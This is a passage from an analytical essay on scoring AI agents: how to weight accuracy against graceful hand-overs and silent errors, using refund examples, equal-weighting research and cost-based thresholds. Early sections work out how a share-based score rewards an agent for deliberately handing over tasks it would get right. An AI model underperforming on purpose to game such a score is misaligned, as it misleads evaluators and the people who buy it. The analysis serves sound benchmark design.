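3. At equal weights, the score goes up if the rise is larger than the fall, which means if 1 − *G* is greater than (*f* + 1) ÷ *n*.
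4. The right-hand side is the agent's failure rate after the hand-over. The score therefore goes up if *G* is below the accuracy that remains.

On a benchmark with many tasks, one hand-over barely changes accuracy, so an agent gains by deliberately handing over a task it would get right whenever its graceful share is below its accuracy. S, with a graceful share of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, would lose by doing this. N would keep gaining until it had handed over 22 refunds it would have got right, leaving it with 68 correct refunds, the same 10 silent mistakes and a score of 0.684.

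Putting more weight on accuracy weakens the incentive to hand over tasks needlessly but doesn't remove it. For any weight *w* on accuracy, a needless hand-over raises the score if (1 − *w*) × (1 − *G*) is greater than *w* times the failure rate after the hand-over, where *G* is the graceful share of failures before it. With two thirds of the weight on accuracy, twelve needless hand-overs still raise N's score from 0.60 to 0.70. The incentive is also stronger for more accurate agents, because each extra hand-over changes the graceful share much more when there are few failures. An agent with 99 correct refunds and one silent mistake could hand over one of the correct refunds, which would raise its graceful share from 0 to 0.50 and lower its accuracy by one percentage point.

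The Intelligence Index uses a share version for AA-Omniscience, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Under the equal weights of version 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro Preview earned 4.1 of 12.5 available points. It would have earned about 4.5 if it had declined a further tenth of all questions, all of them ones it would have got right. Under the current two-to-one weights, Claude Fable 5.1's results on version 1.1 of the test put it close to the break-even point, and declining questions it would have got right could raise its total by less than a hundredth of a point. These calculations show what the formula rewards. They aren't evidence that any developer has exploited it.

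### A threshold that moves with the agent's record

The share version also has no fixed confidence threshold. At equal weights and with many tasks, turning a silent failure into a graceful one raises *a* + *G* in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − *a*). Turning it into a correct result raises the sum in proportion to 1 + *G* ÷ (1 − *a*). Dividing the first gain by the second gives the break-even probability:

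1 ÷ (1 − *a* + *G*).

For S this is 1 ÷ (0.20 + 0.90), or about 91%, so S should hand over a refund that it is 85% sure of. For N the formula gives 10, which is higher than any probability, so N should hand over everything it can until its record changes. Two agents with the same chance of success on the same refund would therefore do best by treating it differently, so a designer can't tell an agent in advance how sure it needs to be.

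Other ratios have moving thresholds too, and some push agents the opposite way. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) scores models by the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Its appendix shows that a model gains by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. The same algebra shows that a guess breaks even when its chance of being right is half the score the model would have without it. A model with a score of 40% therefore gains from any guess more than 20% likely to be right.

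Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) described the hand-over problem for image classifiers in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They looked at tests of how well a confidence score separates a classifier's errors from its correct predictions. They pointed out that a method can do better on these tests by making the classifier less accurate, if the errors it adds are easy to detect. Reporting accuracy alongside the test result exposes this, but anyone who wants a single ranking must then find what they call a "nontrivial weighting" of the two figures. They recommended a combined metric, the standard one in selective classification, partly because it would make manual weighting unnecessary.

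Two years later Traub and colleagues, including Jaeger and Lüth, found that this metric gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. At a minimum, they required any combined score to improve when one of its two factors improves and the other stays fixed. The recommended metric failed this requirement, as did another published metric, which falls as accuracy rises above about 56%.

The share version formally meets this requirement, because it adds *a* and *G* with positive weights. But the agent usually can't change one without changing the other. When it completes a task that it used to hand over, *a* rises and *G* falls, so the total may fall. A stricter requirement would be that a correct result never scores less than a hand-over on the same task. Only the rate version meets this requirement at every weight. *Social Signal Bench* (2026), which scores systems that label social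 signals in video and audio, similarly rejected a ratio that a system could raise by withholding a correct label. The paper calls this "a defect of the definition".

A designer who wants to keep the graceful share could check for needless hand-overs separately. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) does this for small models that answer questions from supplied documents. It collects the questions that a model answers correctly under one set of instructions, then counts how often the model abstains on them under other instructions. For the refunds, this would show how many of S's 18 hand-overs were cases it could do. The method depends on the agent not holding back in the first run, since an agent that did would appear less capable than it is.

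### An agent that never fails

If an agent gets all 100 refunds right, its graceful share is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, so the designer has to choose a value. Setting it to 0 gives the perfect agent an equal-weight score of 0.50, the same as the agent that does nothing. Setting it to 1 gives the perfect agent a score of 1, which seems fairer, but one refund can then decide half the score, even without sampling noise. An agent with 99 correct refunds scores 0.995 if it hands over the last one and 0.495 if it fails silently. In the rate version, the perfect agent scores 1, the agent with one hand-over 0.995, and the agent with one silent mistake 0.99.

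## Is there a good case for equal weighting?

In the rate version of the score, equal weights reward an agent for acting whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Most arguments for equal weights are unrelated to that threshold, and some are quite good.

### When nobody can agree

Suppose a firm's finance department worries most about silent mistakes, while its operations department mainly wants refunds completed. Any unequal split favours one of them, so whoever proposes it owes the other a reason. If nobody has a reason that both accept, equal weighting is the obvious compromise. Most scores that combine several measures also weight them equally, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), and Rabanser and colleagues use a uniform average in their reliability score for agents.

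Equal weights have helped settle real disputes. The psychologist Dawes describes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* how Denver chose a new police bullet in the 1970s. The police wanted a hollow-point bullet that would stop people from firing back, while civil-liberties and minority groups objected that it caused far worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers which qualities mattered, and they named three: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury, and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. This led them to a bullet with more stopping effectiveness and less risk of injury than the one the police were using, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

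The same argument can be made mathematically. If a designer considers every weight from 0 to 1 equally plausible and averages an agent's score over all of them, the result equals the agent's equal-weight score, because the score changes linearly with the weight.

Equal weights are also easy to explain, and a standing rule of half and half stops a designer from looking at the results first and then picking a weight that puts a favoured product on top. In the rate version, for example, any weight above 56% on failure behaviour would put S ahead of N.

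Developers also have a reason to care, since a company competing on a leaderboard will work on whatever raises its score. If the developer got N to hand over all ten refunds it gets wrong, N's score in the rate version would rise from 0.90 to 0.95. To gain as much through accuracy, N would have to complete five of those ten refunds correctly. If failure behaviour counted for only 5% of the score, the ten hand-overs would add just half a point out of 100, and the developer might not bother.

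### What simple weights can predict

The scientific support for equal weights comes from research on prediction. A linear model predicts an outcome, such as a student's later grades, from a weighted sum of measures like test scores and college grades. Regression finds the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes standardised the measures so that all had the same average and spread, then compared fitted weights with equal ones. The table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes in the five studies he reviewed.

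| Outcome to predict | Average human judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | .28 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois graduate students (Illinois judges) | .33 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | .19 | .48 | .38 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | .84 | .97 | Not given |

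Equal weights beat the average judge in every comparison. They also beat fitted weights in three of the four comparisons, although two of those used the same students. The exception had by far the most data, which fits Dawes's explanation that fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample. He estimated that they need 15 or 20 cases per measure to outperform equal weights.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued that equal weights lose little predictive accuracy even when the ideal weights are known. He took *k* uncorrelated, standardised measures whose ideal weights could lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and calculated that using 0.5 for all of them gives an expected loss of less than *k*/96 of the variance in the outcome. The calculation leaves out a factor of two, so the loss should be *k*/48, but with two measures that is still only about 4%.

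### From prediction to preference

Wainer limited his conclusion to people who are "interested solely in prediction". In each of Dawes's studies, the weights could eventually be checked against an outcome, such as the students' grades or the doctors' diagnosis. A benchmark that averages accuracy and failure behaviour usually has no such outcome. If finance and operations disagree about how many completed refunds would make up for one silent mistake, they can't use the correlations in the table to work out who is right. Equal weights also lose their main advantage, because a designer who chooses weights by judgement isn't fitting them to a small sample.

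Dawes extended his argument to outcomes that nobody can measure. His example was the "professional self-actualization" of applicants to graduate school, which would take at least 20 years to observe even with a good definition. He thought it reasonable to add up intelligence, past accomplishments and letters of recommendation anyway, because each is probably positively related to it. A benchmark designer could reason the same way. How well an agent will serve a firm is a real quantity, even if nobody has measured it, and both accuracy and good failure behaviour should increase it.

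Equal weighting is probably the best way to apply the research to agents, but the case for it depends on the measures not being negatively correlated. Dawes notes that if *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and equally spread, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate at 0.80, so it hardly matters which measure gets double weight. He adds that such results seem to hold as long as the correlations between the measures are not negative. If *r* is the correlation between *X* and *Y*, the two sums correlate at (4 + 5*r*) ÷ (5 + 4*r*). That gives 0.93 when *r* is 0.5, but only 0.50 when *r* is −0.5. When *r* is −0.8 it gives zero, so a designer who doubles the weight on accuracy and one who doubles the weight on failure behaviour would produce uncorrelated scores.

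This is somewhat less of a problem for accuracy and the silent-failure-free rate, because every correct result counts towards both. The graceful share of failures has no such built-in link to accuracy. Whichever failure measure is used, one of N and S does better on accuracy and the other on failure behaviour, and there are no other components to dilute the disagreement. Two sets of scores can be highly correlated and still rank different agents first, and only one point separates N from S at the top.

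Critics told Dawes that correlations ignore the costs of different mistakes. He replied that they hadn't named any costs, and that most selection decisions only require a good ranking. The reply is weaker for refunds, because a firm can often name some of the costs, and they affect which agent it should rank first.

### Neutral between which positions?

The OECD handbook says that equal weighting doesn't mean "no weights", and that it can hide a lack of evidence or consensus. In the rate version, equal weights mean that one silent mistake cancels one correct refund. If finance thinks a silent mistake is nine times as bad as a correct refund is good, and operations thinks the two balance, equal weighting is exactly what operations wants.

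Averaging over every possible weight doesn't avoid this, because the answer depends on whether the designer averages over weights or penalties. Someone who regards every penalty from 0 to 9 as equally plausible gets an average penalty of 4.5, equivalent to a weight of about 82% on failure behaviour. That puts S well ahead of N. Weights and penalties are two ways of writing the same rule, so a designer who knows nothing about the right trade-off has no neutral way to choose between them.

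The Denver case also gives less support to equal weights than it first seems to. The experts' ratings for serious injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so weighting the three qualities equally gave about two thirds of the total weight to what was nearly a single quality. The winning bullet improved on the existing one in both effectiveness and risk of injury, so it would have scored higher under any positive weights. Dawes reports that only eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both counts and better on one, so the weights were needed only to choose among those eight.

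The OECD warns that equal weighting can count the same quality twice. In the rate version, S's 80 correct refunds count twice and supply 0.80 of its score of 0.89, while its 18 hand-overs supply only 0.09, although failure behaviour nominally has half the weight. The number of measures matters too. If a designer gives equal weight to all four of one accuracy measure and three failure behaviour measures, failure behaviour gets 75% of the weight.

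### Equal on which scale?

"Is accuracy as important as failure behaviour?" has no clear answer until somebody says how much of each is at stake. Few firms would care about a gain of 0.1 points in accuracy as much as a gain of 20 points in the silent-failure-free rate, whatever they think of the two in general. In multi-attribute utility theory, which deals with choices between options that have several qualities, analysts handle this with a procedure called swing weighting. For the refund agents it would work like this:

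1. The firm sets a range for each component. Here accuracy runs from 80% to 90%, and the silent-failure-free rate from 90% to 98%.
2. It imagines an agent at the bottom of both ranges and decides which component it would rather raise to the top. That improvement gets 100 points.
3. It gives the other improvement points in proportion. If it seems half as valuable, it gets 50.
4. It divides each number by the total, so 100 and 50 become weights of two thirds and one third.

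The weights are valid only for those ranges. If the firm later widens the accuracy scale to run from 0% to 100%, moving from the bottom of the scale to the top is worth ten times as much as before, so the weights have to change to express the same preference. If the firm keeps the old weights, it changes its trade-off without noticing.

Benchmark designers can do the same when they rescale results. Min-max scaling, a common method, gives the worst agent on each component a 0 and the best a 1. Suppose a third agent, T, gets 60 refunds right, hands over 35 and makes 5 silent mistakes. T is worse than S on both accuracy and the silent-failure-free rate, so nobody would choose it over S. The table shows the results of equal weighting on each version of the scale.

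| Scale | N | S | Accuracy points that one point of silent-failure-free rate is worth | Equivalent weight on failure behaviour, without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain percentages | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 | 50% |
| Min-max over N and S | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 56% |
| Min-max over N, S and T | 0.50 | 0.83 | 3.75 | 79% |

All three rows have equal weights, but N wins the first, the second is a tie, and S wins the third easily. The last change happens because T widens the range of accuracy from 10 points to 30, so each point counts for less. The OECD handbook describes the opposite case, in which min-max scaling stretches values that lie close together and so increases their effect on the total.

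Dawes called equal weights on incomparable scales "nonsensical" unless someone standardises the measures first. But standardising makes the trade-off depend on which agents are compared. Plain percentages are easier to defend for accuracy and the silent-failure-free rate, because both are shares of the same tasks and one point of either means one refund in a hundred. The graceful share has a different denominator for every agent, so one point of it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of refunds.

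### Nominal weight and actual influence

Even on fixed scales, the weights don't show how strongly each component affects a ranking. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) measures a component's influence by how much the variance of the overall scores would fall, on average, if that component were held fixed. These figures needn't add up to 100%, because correlated components share some of their influence.

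They give the example of a dean who scores staff equally on publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, publications have an influence of 78% and the others 11% each. (The paper prints 1/63 for the others, but the formula gives 1/9.) Standardising removes this difference, but correlations can still make the influences unequal. If all three have the same variance but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, those two have an influence of 66% each and publications only 23%, so a researcher could fairly complain that publications count for less than a third.

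Paruolo and colleagues found similar gaps in published indices. The Sustainable Society Index gave "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" two sevenths of the weight each, but the first had an influence of 67% and the second 9%, because some of the index's components were negatively correlated. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11% to 33%, but the influences were nearly equal. Equal weights worked as intended in the 2010 version, whose three components had influences of 84% to 90%. Those components varied by similar amounts and were similarly correlated with one another.

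Scores for agents could easily show the same mismatch. Suppose that across a group of agents, the standard deviation is 5 points for accuracy and 25 points for the graceful share, and the two are uncorrelated. With equal weights, accuracy accounts for 25 ÷ (25 + 625), or about 4%, of the variance in the overall scores. To give both components the same influence, the designer would need to put 83% of the weight on accuracy.

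The weights can be right even if the components influence the ranking unequally. If every agent had the same accuracy, accuracy would rightly have no influence at any weight, because it would give a firm no reason to prefer one agent to another. The weights still determine how many points an agent gains or loses on each component. But a designer who says that failure behaviour decides half of the ranking is making a claim about influence, and has to check it against the results.

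Sometimes no reasonable weights will produce the influence a designer wants. For five of their six indices, Paruolo and colleagues tried to calculate the weights that would give each component its declared importance, and in four cases some of the weights were negative. They recommend, among other things, not combining components that involve important trade-offs. That would rule out an overall score for agents like N and S.

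### Other ways to favour a product

Equal weighting stops a designer from adjusting the weights, but it leaves the choice of measure open. Someone who wanted S to win could keep the equal weights and switch to the graceful share.

The developers of a product can also exploit an equally weighted score. Baweja (2026), in *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?*, constructed an example with simulated navigation equipment. The score was an equal average of seven categories, three of which depended on the protective techniques that a system's maker declared. A basic satellite receiver declared to have every technique scored 0.69 in normal conditions and came second of seven, while a better system with inertial sensors scored 0.34. In all four simulated attacks, the basic receiver failed to keep its errors within bounds. Baweja designed the receiver to show that this could happen, so the example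 isn't evidence of how often it does.

Fixing the weights in advance protects more directly against tuning. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper without test data, Lonkar (2026) argues that designers should fix their weights and acceptance limits before they examine any results. This works for a 70:30 split as well as for an equal one. Lonkar doesn't prescribe particular weights and regards them as decisions about the risks of each application.

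The argument about developers' attention is sound, but it supports giving failure behaviour a substantial weight, not exactly half. If failure behaviour counted for 30%, N's developer would still gain three points out of 100 by getting the agent to hand over its ten mistakes. In the share version, developers might put the same attention into needless hand-overs.

### Varying the weights

A designer who has no strong reason to prefer one set of weights can try many and report how often the winner changes. The OECD handbook recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis for any composite score. Baweja's study demonstrates it, but for navigation equipment rather than AI agents, and all of the study's data come from a simulation by a single author at a company.

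Baweja compared seven designs in five situations: normal operation and four kinds of attack. For each situation, Baweja drew 2,000 random sets of weights for the seven categories, ranked the designs under each set, and counted how often the winner differed from the most frequent winner. This happened in 22% of draws in normal operation but only about 1% in each attack, because one design with several independent sources of navigation data was better than the rest under almost any weights when attacked. The figure across all five situations was 5.3%, which hides the difference between normal operation and the attacks.

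The 22% depends partly on which designs took part. In normal operation, the best design's main rival was the receiver Baweja had built to exploit the score. Some of the random draws also put nearly all the weight on a single category. When Baweja kept the weights close to equal, the winner changed in 0.4% of draws across all situations. Small departures from equality therefore made little difference for these seven designs, but this result can't establish that equal weighting was the right starting point.

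The table shows how often each agent would win if the designer chose the weight on failure behaviour at random from a given range. No simulation is necessary for N and S.

| Measure of failure behaviour | Range of weights | N wins | S wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent-failure-free rate | 0% to 100% | 56% | 44% |
| Silent-failure-free rate | 40% to 60% | 78% | 22% |
| Graceful share of failures | 0% to 100% | 10% | 90% |
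| Graceful share of failures | 40% to 60% | 0% | 100% |

S's advantage in the last row comes from the choice of denominator, even though the row looks perfectly stable. The OECD handbook therefore recommends varying the measures, the scales and the method of combining them, as well as the weights. With only two agents and two components, a designer can publish the break-even weight for each measure. Finance and operations can then see whether their disagreement about the weights changes which agent they should buy.

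## Can the weights be derived from what failures cost?

Finance and operations might agree on what a wrong refund costs the firm, even if they never agree on how important failure behaviour is. If they also know what a correct refund and a hand-over are worth, they can calculate the weight.

### Chow's rule

Engineers used this approach long before language models existed. Chow (1957) designed a machine for reading printed characters that could decline to read an unclear one, and assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. The rule now named after Chow comes from a 1970 paper and needs only one number. If a correct reading costs 0 and an error costs 1, that number is the cost of a rejection, *c*, which lies between them. When the most likely reading has probability *p*, accepting it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the machine should accept it if *p* is greater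 than 1 − *c* and reject it otherwise.

If rejecting a case is a fifth as bad as misclassifying it, a model should classify the case only when its probability of being right is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the model doesn't need an exact probability, only whether it is above the threshold, because the decision would be the same at 88% as at 96%. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys later work on the idea, including uses in medical diagnosis and engineering, where a model can leave uncertain cases to a human expert.

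Chow's rule in this form treats all errors alike, whereas cost-sensitive classification lets their costs differ. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from a table that gives the cost of every possible decision in every situation. The program estimates how likely each situation is and chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as though something improbable were true.

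Elkan's example is a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should approve a $10 payment if it is at least 60% sure that the payment is legitimate, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% sure.

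Elkan recommends training the classifier in the ordinary way and using the costs only when turning its probabilities into decisions. Two banks with different costs could then use the same classifier.

### The refunds in money

Suppose a clerk would handle all 100 refund requests without an agent. Each refund the agent gets right saves $5 of the clerk's time. Each hand-over adds $1, because the clerk still does the usual work and also reads the agent's note. The cost of a silent error depends on the business. A camera shop may lose $50 on average, since it rarely recovers a wrong payment. A shop that refunds small vouchers may lose only $6, because customers complain and the clerk corrects the mistake.

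In the camera shop, N earns 90 × $5 and loses 10 × $50, a net loss of $50. S earns 80 × $5, loses 18 × $1 on hand-overs and 2 × $50 on silent errors, and gains the shop $282. In the voucher shop, N gains $390 and S gains $370. Before silent errors are counted, N earns $68 more than S, but it makes eight more of them, so the two are equal when a silent error costs $68 ÷ 8 = $8.50.

These prices convert directly into a weight for the rate version of the score. There, a correct result earns 1 point, a silent failure earns 0, and the points for a graceful failure equal the weight on failure behaviour. For the camera shop:

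1. The three endings are worth $5, −$1 and −$50.
2. Adding $50 to each gives $55, $49 and $0.
3. Dividing by $55 gives 1, 0.89 and 0.

The weight on failure behaviour is therefore 0.89, which is also the confidence threshold for acting. In general, if a correct result is worth *V*, a hand-over costs *H* and a silent error costs *E*, the weight on failure behaviour is

(*E* − *H*) ÷ (*V* + *E*).

| Cost of a silent error | N | S | Weight on failure behaviour |
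|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $440 | $380 | 0 |
| $6 | $390 | $370 | 0.45 |
| $7 | $380 | $368 | 0.50 |
| $8.50 | $365 | $365 | 0.56 |
| $50 | −$50 | $282 | 0.89 |
| $500 | −$4,550 | −$618 | 0.99 |

No single weight suits both shops. The voucher shop would choose the wrong agent if it relied on a benchmark with a weight of 0.89, and so would the camera shop with a weight of 0.45. Equal weights are exactly right only if a silent error costs $7, which is the value of a correct refund plus twice the cost of a hand-over. Scoring by accuracy alone is right if a silent error costs no more than a hand-over.

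Working in money also determines which denominator to use. Each way a task can end has a price that doesn't depend on the agent's results on other tasks, so the total always ranks agents in the same order as the rate version. No set of fixed prices can reproduce the share version, because there the value of a hand-over changes with the agent's record.

The table also shows when a shop would do better without an agent, which a score alone doesn't. N scores a respectable 0.90 in the rate version at any weight, but the camera shop would be $50 better off leaving everything to the clerk. If a silent error cost $500, the shop should use neither agent, although S would still rank well above N.

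### Counting the same loss twice

Cost tables are easy to get wrong. Elkan found a mistake in the costs published with a set of German loan data. They were 0 for any correct decision, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid (the lost profit) and 5 for lending to one who defaulted (the lost principal). But when a bank refuses a loan, its cash is the same whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal must cost the same.

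Elkan checks this with two groups of four customers. In the first group, the bank lends to one customer who repays and one who defaults, and refuses one who would have repaid and one who would have defaulted. It earns 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4. In the second group, all four customers get loans and repay them, so the bank gains 4. The real difference between the groups is 8, but the published costs total 6 for the first group and 0 for the second, a difference of only 6. Elkan proposes measuring every outcome from the same starting point, the bank's position before the decision.

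A firm could make a similar mistake with its refunds by counting the clerk's time twice. A hand-over adds only the $1 of time the clerk spends on the note. The clerk also spends $5 of time on the refund, but would have spent that anyway, and the firm has already credited the agent with $5 for each refund that saves this work. If the firm counted a hand-over as $6, the break-even cost of a silent error would rise from $8.50 to $19.75, and a firm whose silent errors cost $15 would buy N when it should buy S.

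The firm can use the $6 figure if it measures every cost relative to a correct refund instead. A correct refund then costs $0, a hand-over costs $6, and a silent error in the camera shop costs $55. The *c* in Chow's rule is 6 ÷ 55, or about 0.11, which gives the same threshold of 89%.

### The same models under five job titles

In *SecLens*, Halder, Saxena and colleagues (2026) tested how much model rankings depend on the role of the person using them. They gave 12 language models 406 pieces of code from 93 open-source projects. Half contained a confirmed security vulnerability, and the other half were the same functions after the official fix. The team calculated up to 35 measures for each model, including detection, cost, speed and reliability of output, and wrote weightings for five roles. Each weighting distributes 80 points among 12 to 16 of the measures to produce a score from 0 to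 100.

The sharpest disagreement is between the chief information security officer, who worries about missed vulnerabilities, and the head of engineering, who worries about false alarms that waste developers' time. The officer's profile gives 10 points to the share of vulnerabilities found, weighted by severity, and 8 to avoiding misses among serious ones. The engineering profile gives 12 points to precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and a good deal to speed and cost. The table ranks seven of the 12 models by their scores with the code directly in the prompt.

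| Model | Rank for the security officer | Rank for the head of engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4 | 12 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 12 | 3 |

Across all 12 models, the two rankings correlate at about −0.67, so a model that suits one role tends not to suit the other. The models at the bottom of the table rarely call code vulnerable. GPT-5.4, for example, found only about 10% of the broken access control vulnerabilities, though 80% of the ones it reported were real. In a second test, where 11 of the models worked as agents and searched the project's files themselves, GPT-5.4 ranked first for the head of engineering and last for the security officer.

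Different weights can still produce nearly the same ranking. The security researcher's and security officer's profiles rank the 12 models in the same order, except that the ninth and tenth swap places. The two profiles share only about half of their measures, but both reward models that find most of the vulnerabilities.

The paper's main result is a difference of up to 31 points between roles in a single model's score, though its own figures give 32.7 for Qwen3-Coder. This is weaker evidence than the rankings, because some profiles produce higher scores overall. The profile for autonomous agents gives every model at least 77.9, so a model's scores can differ widely between two roles even if it ranks the same in both.

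Halder and colleagues based the weights in *SecLens* on published job descriptions, industry security frameworks and practitioners' judgement, not on what failures cost. They acknowledge that organisations may disagree about the priorities of the same role. The closest they come to a cost estimate is the severity scale, which counts a missed critical vulnerability as four times as bad as a missed minor one, but the real ratio might be far higher. The researchers ran each test only once, and the top three in the head of engineering's ranking are within 0.6 points of one another, so their order could easily be due to chance.

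The study doesn't compare accuracy with graceful failure either. None of its measures rewards a model for saying that it isn't sure, although the profile for autonomous agents is supposed to assess whether the agent can identify what it can and can't do. Its "graceful degradation" measure is how similar a model's accuracy is on common and rare types of vulnerability. *SecLens* shows that reasonable people can need opposite rankings when one kind of error matters more to them than another, but it can't show how often this happens with hand-overs and silent errors.

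### Prices that nobody knows

A rough estimate of what failures cost is often enough to choose an agent, although the usual objection to this method is that firms don't know those costs. With the prices above, the firm only has to decide whether a silent error costs more or less than $8.50. If finance says $20 and operations says $50, the firm should buy the same agent either way, because both estimates are above $8.50.

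Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use ranges in this way. They put a dollar price on each error, each second of waiting and each abstention, defined as what the user would pay to avoid it. They tested six models on 500 difficult mathematics questions and calculated which was best at error prices from $0.0001 to $10,000. For the vast majority of combinations of error price and waiting price, the best model was one of the same three, and it often stayed the same over a wide range of prices. When waiting cost nothing, models that reason at length before answering were the better choice above a threshold error price, which the paper gives as $0.01 in some places and $0.20 in others. The experiments didn't test the price of abstention because none of the models could abstain.

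Sometimes the range includes the break-even point. If the firm thinks $6 and $50 are equally likely, it can use the average, $28, because its expected gain changes linearly with the cost. At that cost, N gains $170 and S gains $326. A cost of $28 is equivalent to a weight of 0.82 on failure behaviour, whereas averaging the weights for $6 and $50 would give 0.67. Working in money therefore removes the earlier difficulty about whether to average weights or penalties, at least for a firm that wants to maximise its expected gain.

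It is harder to decide whose costs to include. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the price of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice claims in four steps:

1. A successful claim costs about $500,000.
2. A doctor faces about one claim per 100,000 diagnoses, and two thirds of claims involve a genuine error.
3. About one diagnosis in 100 is wrong.
4. About one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 therefore leads to a claim, which gives a price of $333 per error.

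Elsewhere they put the figure at about $1,000. Both figures cover only what the error costs the doctor or the insurer. The patients affected by the other 1,499 errors may have suffered serious harm, but that harm adds nothing to the price. This problem is especially bad for silent failures, because a customer who doesn't notice a missing refund won't complain. The error may even look profitable in the firm's accounts. A price meant to guide a benchmark has to include losses to customers and others, which the firm may have no record of.

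Some costs are too uncertain even for a range. Lonkar would express costs in money only where evidence supports the estimate, and otherwise report the number of errors in each severity class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) replaces costs with limits on how often a classifier may abstain. A firm whose clerk can take 20 hand-overs in every 100 requests might choose the agent with the fewest silent errors within that limit. This would select S, but it treats the first 20 hand-overs as free and so leaves out the voucher shop's reason for preferring N.

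### Publishing the counts

A public benchmark's designers can't know what failures cost each user, but they can publish how many runs ended in each way. Anyone can then multiply those counts by their own prices, as the two shops did with 90, 0 and 10 for N and 80, 18 and 2 for S.

The figures for question answering already allow something close to this. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 54% of the questions right and about 40.5% wrong, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 43% right and about 33% wrong. Suppose a company values a correct answer at $5 and pays $1 for each remaining question, treating all of these as abstentions. Gemini is the better choice if a wrong answer costs less than about $9.90. But Gemini loses money if a wrong answer costs more than about $6.50, and Claude does if it costs more than about $5.80. Both therefore lose money whenever Claude is the better choice, so the company should then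 use neither for questions this difficult.

Three counts aren't always enough. If N's ten silent errors were all on $6 vouchers and S's two were on $100 cameras, N would gain $390 and S only $182. Benchmarks should break the counts down by how much was at stake. They should also count visible errors and harmful actions separately, since each has its own cost. A breakdown by type of task would let a firm whose customers mostly return cameras give those cases more weight than the benchmark did.

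An agent that adjusts its caution to the penalty for a mistake would have different counts in the camera shop and the voucher shop, so a single set of counts may still underrate it.

### Choosing prices to suit a product

Whoever sets the failure costs can influence which agent wins. A company selling N could argue that hand-overs annoy customers, so each one should be counted as costing $5 instead of $1. The break-even cost of a silent error would then rise from $8.50 to $17.50, and N would win in many more shops.

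Even if the prices are fixed before the test, as Lonkar recommends for weights, a seller who already knows that its agent rarely hands over can propose a high price for hand-overs. The published counts protect better against this, because a buyer who doubts the $5 can recalculate the score with $1.

Prices are also easier to challenge than weights. If a seller says that a hand-over costs $5, the firm can check this by timing its clerk. A critic who disputes the seller's claim that failure behaviour deserves 30% of the score can only offer another opinion.

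### One very expensive mistake

Averages work badly when a few failures cost far more than the rest. Suppose an agent publishes a customer's bank details once in 10,000 refunds, costing the firm $100,000 each time. That adds an average of $10 to the cost of each refund, or $1,000 per 100 refunds, more than three times what S gains for the camera shop.

A test with 100 refunds has about a 99% chance of missing the leak. If the leak happened once in the test, the estimated cost would be $1,000 per refund, a hundred times too high. The cost-weighted score would therefore depend almost entirely on whether one rare event occurred.

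A larger test helps, but it has to be very large. Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below one in 1,000. The same formula gives about 30,000 cases for a rate below one in 10,000. Designers who can't run that many may prefer to leave such failures out of the average and make avoiding them a pass-or-fail requirement. They can still weight ordinary outcomes by their cost.

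### When the clerk has too much to do

A fixed cost per hand-over is accurate only if the clerk has time for them all. One agent that hands over 18 refunds a day may cause no trouble, but ten such agents send the same clerk 180. Customers then wait longer, and the clerk may start approving cases without reading them properly.

Lonkar includes this in a rule for when a person should review a result. If a review costs *c*, an error costs *L*, and the reviewer still gets a proportion *r* of cases wrong, review is worthwhile only when the system's probability of being right is below 1 − *r* − *c* ÷ *L*. Tired reviewers and long queues lower that threshold, so the system should act on its own more often.

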